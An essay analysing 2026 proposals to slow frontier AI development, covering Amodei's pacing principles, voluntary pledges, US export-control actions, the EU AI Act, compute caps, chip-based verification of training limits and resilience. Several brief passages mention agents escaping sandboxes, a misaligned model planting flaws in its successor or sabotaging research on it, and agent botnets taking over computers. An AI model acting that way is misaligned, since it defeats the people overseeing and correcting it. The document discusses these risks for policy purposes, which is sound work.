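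Sam Altman and Elon Musk both agreed with him the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI too. Musk's endorsement was three words long, and Anthropic is a large customer of his data centres.

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, thought the proposal far too weak. Days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon's views. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) replies that if he really agreed, he would halt his company's most advanced research, especially its work on agents that can create their own successors. She doesn't trust sandboxes to contain such agents, since agents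 have already escaped from them.

Olson's precedent is the 1974 moratorium that leading biologists called on some gene-splicing experiments. The halt was short, which strengthens the precedent. In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules about how securely a laboratory had to contain each kind of experiment. But only a few laboratories could do the work at the time, and none had investors expecting a return on hundreds of billions of dollars. Olson argues that AI companies could still make a lot of money by helping customers use their existing models. That is probably true of the industry as a whole, but a company that stopped alone might lose those customers to a rival with a better model.

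In November, Amodei rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

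The speed limit is the newest of these ideas and probably the hardest to enforce. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, so a regulator couldn't tell from it whether the company had broken a limit of twice that pace. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power AI agents may use for research that no person has approved, would be easier to check, though companies would look for ways to make more progress within the limit.

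Other critics object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow down. A slowdown that froze every company in its present position would benefit the leader. In a newsletter on the same subject, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. These objections don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic set the pace.

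The programmer Jeremy Howard suggested a different rule in June, which Willison (2026) quoted. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. The frontier would keep advancing under this rule, though Howard argues that by definition it would stop. A rival could use the best model to build a better one, then become the leader and fall under the rule itself. The rule would do more to prevent one company from pulling far ahead, which is Howard's real concern, since he doesn't want to slow self-improvement at all.

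### How much voluntary promises are worth

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause by itself if its safeguards fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on. This argument about incentives is hard to fault. If one of five companies equally close to a dangerous model stops, the other four keep racing, and the one that stopped loses its influence over how they do it. But Anthropic could have given the same argument when it made the promise, so the promise was weakest in the situation it was meant for.

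OpenAI's Preparedness team is a less clear case. It assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, repeated the story. An OpenAI spokesperson then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

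According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides of the dispute accept that senior staff in existing teams now hold responsibility for the separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. It remains unclear whether one group still looks at all the risks together, which would matter for a danger that spans more than one risk area, such as a model that uses its hacking skill to interfere with research on its successor. Either way, the company was able to reorganize the people who check its most dangerous models without asking or telling anyone outside.

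The White House has relied on promises as well. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed what they called an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That summary may be a little harsh, since some of the audits are external and, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering making the framework binding. Until it does, a company that fails an audit faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

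Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Karpf makes the most important criticism of this approach, which is that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei said the evaluators would be able to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Yet Anthropic kept the right to require redactions, which a bank doesn't have over its supervisors' findings, and used it heavily on METR's November report.

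On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as some people who want AI to develop faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the company's decision to drop its commitment to pause.

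In his second essay, Amodei answers the charge of racing by calling Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field, but maintains that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doesn't think this is a good trade-off, because other companies also copy the race to superintelligence and he considers the good practices badly inadequate. Altman offered evaluators access within hours of Anthropic's announcement, which is some evidence that practices spread the way Amodei describes. Promises to hold back dangerous models spread as well. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, pledged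 not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its severe risks below thresholds set in advance. But less than two years later, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, so companies can still abandon a widely adopted practice once it becomes a burden.

### Government access and the power to withhold a model

A government can impose rules on companies that haven't volunteered to follow them. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many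 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

The episode shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market in a day. But it did so with a law written for other purposes and without published criteria, so companies can't know what would make a model acceptable. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Thirty days is also short, less than half the time METR spent at Anthropic. Because the period counts back from the release date, the model may already have been in use inside the company for months.

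Amodei would prefer something more like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that a qualified third party should test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block only models that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A government agency could do the testing, or private firms that the government authorizes and inspects.

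The comparison with aircraft is useful up to a point. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model can become more capable the month after it passes certification because someone gave it better tools. Regulators also learned how to test aircraft from decades of crashes that each killed a limited number of people. For AI, the agency would have to set standards before testing methods were settled, and Amodei himself wrote that rules made too early might have missed the most important risks.

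The bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, was weaker than the essay. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and the bill would override some state laws. Requiring proof of imminent danger defeats the purpose of acting early, because the evidence might not exist until two weeks before it was too late. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not weaken companies' liability for harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points, though he considers liability insufficient by itself. A company can't pay damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts it, so the threat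 of a lawsuit is least effective at deterring the largest harms.

State laws so far mostly require disclosure. Amodei names three that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The Californian law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, which few other rules mention. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These laws would help outsiders notice a warning sign, but California can't use SB 53 to block a model.

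The European Union has, at least on paper, the strongest power over frontier models of any democracy, though nobody yet knows how firmly the European Commission will use it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But most of the developer's duties begin when it puts a model on the European market, so an American company that used a model only for its own research, the use most likely to produce an intelligence explosion, could remain outside them.

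### Limits on computing power

Computing power is the easiest input to control because it is physical. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and the data centers that house them are large and use enough electricity to be hard to hide. A government can require testing or permission for training runs above a certain threshold, and the European and Californian laws already use thresholds to impose some duties. It can also cap the size of training runs or block chip sales to another country. At best, such limits restrain even developers who have made no promises, and they don't require anyone to judge a model's intentions.

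The main weakness of a compute cap is that better software does more with the same chips. According to Chan and colleagues, software efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need a sixteenth of that in 18 months, or about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold. To keep capability constant, a regulator would have to halve the cap about every 4.5 months, and more often if AI sped up software progress. Each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rule.

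A cap on single training runs also leaves out the experiments that take up most of a company's research computing. AI agents could run millions of small experiments without approaching the cap, so a limit meant to slow recursive self-improvement would have to cover a company's total research computing. Inspectors would then need to distinguish research from serving customers, which uses the same chips in the same buildings. That is partly why Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the industry's massive infrastructure as a complication for monitoring or enforcing a slowdown.

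A temporary cap might also make progress more sudden than it would have been without one. If companies keep buying chips while the cap lasts, they can train a much larger model as soon as it ends. A cap that rises slowly on a published schedule would avoid most of this jump.

For now, the United States mainly limits other countries' computing power. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called in September for the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Amodei supports three bills in Congress on chips and the machines that make them. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Such a system could later help check compliance with an international agreement, whatever its sponsors intend.

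### Agreements between states

A country can slow down alone only for as long as its lead lasts. If American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and halve their pace while the Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead is gone after a year. It might last longer in practice, because followers learn from the leader's published work and may slow down when there is less of it. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Even so, a slowdown of several years needs an agreement.

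Amodei wants to begin where every country stands to gain, for example with an agreement that nobody will use AI to make biological weapons. The United States and China took a small step during a state visit in September 2026, when the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. Amodei also wants to maintain the export controls, which makes agreement harder because the Chinese government would have to trust an arrangement with a country that is trying to hold back Chinese industry. The controls might also give China a reason to negotiate, if the United States offered to relax them.

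For an actual limit on training, each side would have to know whether the other was keeping to it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method with three parts:

1. Governments keep track of who owns the advanced chips, from the factory onwards.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights of whatever model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of the training run. Inspectors choose snapshots at random and repeat small parts of the computation to see whether the record could have produced them.

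Random checks work well against a large violation. If inspectors examine three chips in every thousand, and a forbidden run uses 1,000 chips, they have about a 95% chance of examining at least one of those chips. A frontier training run uses far more than 1,000. Inspectors would not need to copy the whole model or learn how it works, which matters to companies and governments that want to protect secrets.

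The method fails on undeclared chips, because inspectors can't take samples from a building they don't know about. As software improves, the same computing work would fit in a smaller hidden building. Satellite images, electricity records and intelligence agencies could help find large sites. Insiders might report others, though few people in an authoritarian state would dare to. Chipmakers would also have to design and manufacture chips that save snapshots, and replacing the existing chips could take years.

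Preparation matters more than agreement here. New START took 21 months, even though its negotiators could build on decades of earlier treaties and inspections, and negotiators on AI would have almost none. If governments developed the chips and tested the inspections now, they could sign a limit fairly quickly after a frightening incident. Without that work, they might all want a limit but have no way to check compliance.

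### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, think the effort should go instead into societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. This means preparing society to withstand harm from AI, regardless of who built the model or whether anyone had inspected it. Software companies would use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers found them. Firms that make DNA to order would screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences. Hospitals would keep backup systems that work when the network fails.

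Work on resilience can start before any warning sign appears, because repaired software is useful even if no singularity comes. Resilience also protects against models that no other control covers, including stolen models and those whose weights anyone can download. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands could make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few companies never making a serious mistake.

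In Amodei's botnet example, a swarm of agents would have much less to take over if owners had already repaired most of the vulnerable computers. That resilience might prevent more damage than a six-month delay. But repairs are slow too. A hospital may run the same software for ten years, and some devices never receive an update. If AI advances at four times its old pace, those ten years would bring what used to be forty years of progress.

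Resilience is a much less convincing safeguard against what might happen inside an AI laboratory. Screening DNA orders and repairing servers does not stop a misaligned model from putting a flaw into its successor, and preparing well for ordinary harms does not ensure that society can recover from every kind. People who expect AI to remain a tool that others misuse will reasonably put resilience first, while those who fear losing control of AI that designs AI can treat it as a useful supplement. It is also one of the few controls that do not require a signed agreement.

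### Concentrated power and the cost of delay

Every strong control gives power to whoever operates it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called Amodei's first essay a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating enormous power with Anthropic. Mistral made a similar complaint about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Both have a commercial interest in open models, as Amodei has in closed ones. The concern is still legitimate, because large companies can more easily afford expensive tests, and a limit on new frontier models protects companies that already have one. If a company keeps its best model for its own research during a slowdown, it might increase its lead.

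Governments are a danger too. Amodei warns that fully automated armies could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that AI could assemble a detailed picture of every citizen's life from public information. Officials who can withhold a model from the public may also want to keep it for themselves. Narrow legal grounds, appeals to a court and published reasons would reduce the risk. The action against Anthropic in June shows why they matter, because the public still doesn't know what standard the government applied. But a court case could easily take longer than the three months between two thresholds. The best compromise is probably to let a regulator stop a model immediately for a short fixed period, and require the regulator to convince a court before extending the stop.

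Delay also leads to deaths if AI would have prevented them. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. By this calculation, removing a hundredth of that risk would justify a year's delay, but if the risk were a thousand times smaller, even removing all of it would not.

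The calculation leaves out things such as future generations, illness that doesn't kill, and the possibility that a slowdown lets a less careful country take the lead. It probably overstates the harm of a delay. By Amodei's figures, new drugs take seven or eight years to pass through clinical trials and approval, so the pace of frontier AI only partly determines when patients get a treatment. He suggests that regulators start setting standards now for accepting computer simulations in place of some experiments. If that shortened the process by a year, it could make up for a year's delay at the frontier. Much of the benefit may also come from existing models that hospitals and businesses have hardly begun to use.

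Even people who want AI as fast as possible can have a reason to accept some pacing. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argues that slower progress is smoother and therefore faster in the end. A serious accident could lead to a ban much longer and cruder than any slowdown now under discussion. The strength of this argument depends on the controls, because a year of delay in which nobody improved the tests, the laws or the software in hospitals would have all the drawbacks of pacing and almost none of the benefit.
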